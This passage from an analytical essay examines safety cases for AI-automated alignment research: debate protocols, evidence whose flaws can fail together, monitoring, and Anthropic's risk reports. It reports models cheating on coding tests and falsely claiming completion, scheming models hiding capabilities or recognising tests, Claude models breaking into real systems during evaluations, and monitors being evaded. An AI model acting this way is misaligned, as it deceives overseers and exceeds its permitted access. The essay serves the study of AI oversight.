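They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". It also doesn't extend to settings where a few errors could be catastrophic, because claims 3 and 4 fail there. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published the debate protocol that the sketch relied on. This helps most with the part of claim 2 that a proof can settle, but doesn't improve the accuracy of human judgement.

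### The objection from safety engineering

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power, where Britain formally introduced them in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term without enough of the method. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design, and they keep revising it until they retire the system. AI safety cases tend to argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that nobody would accept this for an aircraft, because aircraft are safe as a result of engineering decisions made throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

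The usual reason for wanting AI safety cases is that safety cases have worked in other industries. That record gives little reason to expect the same in AI if developers leave out the practices behind it. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case merely rubber-stamps a decision, and cite the official review of the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006.

Their survey includes the debate sketch, but their detailed criticisms concern other papers, and I doubt that their main criticism fully applies to the sketch.

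The sketch bases its argument on how developers train the agent and restrict its surroundings, and on evidence collected throughout deployment. Buhl and colleagues also want outsiders to verify regularly that developers follow the deployment rules. The criticism is stronger when applied to what the sketch leaves out, because it analyses only one danger, false research papers, and merely names two others, malicious code and escape from the data centre.

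Feakins and colleagues recommend practices such as keeping a hazard log, which records each known danger and what the developers have done about it, and naming a person who accepts the remaining risk. These practices would make it harder to forget an open defeater. A log could record that reviewers may overlook a certain kind of error, but without the right answers, nobody could say how often they do. Feakins and colleagues also expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI.

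### Misleading assessments without sabotage

A year after the debate sketch, three of its four authors joined Aleksandr Bowkis in a more pessimistic paper. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps to research the safety of the next. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy that system and it helps to assess its own successor. The paper argues that the assessment could be badly wrong even if none of the systems doing the research is scheming.

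Some of the difficulty is in interpreting individual pieces of research. Suppose an experiment shows that a detector catches lies in a small model that researchers trained to deceive. Somebody has to judge how far this result applies to a larger model that might have learned to deceive by itself. Making that judgement is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, and an AI system that learns from people's flawed judgements on such tasks will learn the flaws too.

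People make these errors already, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in AI-written research, partly because training on human approval leaves in place the ones that reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, even ones a person could fix in seconds. For instance, an AI system doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from cues too subtle for people to notice, so a model could detect a test even if the file name were harmless. Once AI systems design the measures of success, a flaw in one measure can spread to every study that optimises for it.

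The paper's evidence from existing models is suggestive at best. It cites developers' reports from spring 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. Newer models have replaced both. More importantly, testers could count these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. The figures show that models sometimes pass off bad work as good, but not how often they do so on tasks where nobody knows the answer.

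Waiting for events to expose a mistaken assessment is too dangerous, so the assessment has to be right the first time.

### Adding up evidence that can fail together

An assessment can also go wrong even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next system is not scheming. The combined evidence is strong if the papers are independent, but all ten might rely on the same theory of how models acquire their characters. If that theory is wrong, all ten could be misleading.

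Suppose an unsafe system has a 10% chance of passing each of three tests, and a safe system always passes. If the tests are independent, an unsafe system passes all three with probability 0.1³, or one in 1,000. If the odds that the system is safe were even before testing, three passes raise them to 1,000 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a single flaw that lets an unsafe system pass everything. Perhaps the system can recognise tests. The probability that an unsafe system passes all three becomes

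$$0.05+0.95\times 0.001\approx 0.051,$$

and the odds fall to about 20 to 1. Somebody who began by giving the system a 20% chance of being unsafe would now put it at about 1.3%, instead of 0.025%.

For $n$ tests that an unsafe system each passes with probability $q$, and a probability $c$ of a shared flaw, the odds are

$$\frac{1}{c+(1-c)\,q^{\,n}}\ \text{to}\ 1.$$

As the number of tests grows, the odds approach a limit of $1/c$. Ten independent tests would give odds of ten billion to 1, but a 5% chance of a shared flaw reduces that to 20 to 1. Adding a fourth test that shares the flaw to the original three barely changes the odds, but adding one that is immune to it raises them to about 196 to 1.

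Checking each test separately would not reveal the problem. In the example, the flaw raises an unsafe system's chance of passing any single test from 10% to 14.5%. But if the original 10% already accounts for the flaw, each test's pass rate is the same as it would be without the flaw, and the combined odds are still about 20 to 1.

The odds therefore depend almost entirely on the 5%, which is a judgement. At 1% they would be 91 to 1, and at 20% they would be 5 to 1. Measured correlations between AI judges are some guide to how often checkers fail together, but they come from questions with known answers. The dependence can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a new system that learns to manipulate its own training, which would make every study that assumed this was impossible unreliable at the same time.

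#### Ways to handle the dependence

Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian networks, which some safety engineers already use. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain statements with probabilities attached, and its arrows show which statements depend on which. In the example, an arrow would run from "the system can recognise tests" to each of the three results. Anyone building the network for a safety case has to write down this shared assumption and assign it a probability. They still have to find that probability some other way, and the diagram will omit any assumption that nobody has noticed.

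Existing debate protocols do not solve this either, because they mostly combine answers using fixed logical rules. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways.

Relying on a few key papers would leave fewer dependencies to work out, but if an AI system chooses the papers, people have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an AI system write a small set of new studies that capture what a large body of research found. Researchers would score the set by how well another AI system could predict the original conclusions from it. People could then examine the smaller set more carefully. But if the original conclusions share a mistake, a set that predicts them well will probably contain it too.

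### Checking the process as well as the work

Carlsmith is more hopeful and thinks there is "a real shot" at safely automating alignment research. His immediate target is a system about as good at this research as the best human experts. Overseeing it should be much easier than overseeing a superintelligence, and it could then help with the harder problem.

Carlsmith's argument also relies on evidence about how the work came about. Someone reading a string theory textbook by a group of professors, for example, can check the physics, or can ask who the professors are and how they wrote it. Reviewers of human research do some of both. They usually have good reason to believe that a colleague is honestly trying to get things right, but less reason to believe this of an AI system. Carlsmith wants to replace that trust with experiments on how models' behaviour carries over from work that people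 can check to work that they can't, and with methods for examining what happens inside models.

He would start by automating empirical research, where experiments and predictions can expose mistakes. People have a good record of judging this kind of work, but a much weaker one with conceptual work such as philosophy, which some alignment research resembles. Large amounts of automated empirical work could then test oversight methods that would help people evaluate the more conceptual research. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve many of the same evaluation problems, though mistakes in other fields may be less dangerous.

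Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. agree that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to turn many different results into one estimate of risk. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can do this for a first automated researcher without much help from AI. Bowkis et al. think people get this step systematically wrong. They also object that there is no direct way to measure how well a system's performance carries over to tasks nobody can evaluate, which is a problem for Carlsmith's evidence about process.

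More empirical research would help if it could find the shared flaws. For instance, if experiments showed that models rarely recognise a certain kind of test, the 5% in the example might fall to 1%. Research would help less with flaws in assumptions that no available experiment can test. I think the disagreement is mostly about which kind of flaw is more common, and neither paper has data on that.

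Scheming would make Carlsmith's plan harder to carry out, because a scheming system could behave well while researchers studied it. Researchers would then have to rely more on checking the system's work. Carlsmith would use such systems only for research that people can check very thoroughly, and preferably only for long enough to find a way to rule out scheming.

The process includes people as well as models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a measure of whether the people who approve such work understand it. The paper proposes that independent auditors select pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them without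 AI assistance. If they can't, work on those pieces would stop until they can. These audits would catch people approving work they don't understand, but people can understand an argument well and still miss its flaw.

### What Anthropic's risk reports claim

Developers already publish documents that resemble safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains eight claims, stated with varying confidence, about the danger that its models will deliberately cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that the models have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive (affecting their behaviour across a wide range of situations). If they did, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

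Anthropic's risk report claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the report concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, so it is a shared assumption like the one in the three-test example. The report supports its claim about unknown misalignment with experience of earlier models and an assessment of the current ones, among other things. Both are reassuring only if a misaligned model would have shown detectable signs of misalignment.

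The models do badly on tests of hidden reasoning and of disguising their actions, which is the evidence that their covert capabilities are weak. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and hide its abilities. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, and also notes that capabilities could change suddenly with scale.

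Another part of the report argues, in Mowshowitz's summary, that a model would have to think about a harmful plan so much that monitoring would catch it at least once. Suppose monitoring has an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt. Ten attempts would then all escape notice about 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that the monitors cannot detect that kind of attempt, all ten would escape about 5% of the time.

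#### Incidents that monitoring missed

Events in 2026 tested this with real failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts selected with an AI-run search. The search missed some relevant transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Staff found the fourth case in those transcripts.

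Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known cases again and no others as severe. This is useful evidence, but four cases is a small sample. A search that catches only 47% of such cases would still find all four about one time in 20. The evidence is also limited because earlier searches had already found these four cases, and because a Claude model was reviewing the work of other Claude models.

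Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" and gives the four incidents as the reason. A safety case should revise its conclusion in this way when a defeater turns out to be real. The new rating is still a judgement, because no calculation derives it from the incidents.

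#### What outside reviewers could check

METR (2025), an outside reviewer, thought that an earlier pilot report by Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliable the company's monitoring was. In a later test, METR (2026) found that a researcher working inside Anthropic could get past the monitors with modest effort, but that current models would find this very hard because the monitors could also read the models' planning.

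Reviewers' access to evidence has varied a great deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine the argument but not the evidence behind it. Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
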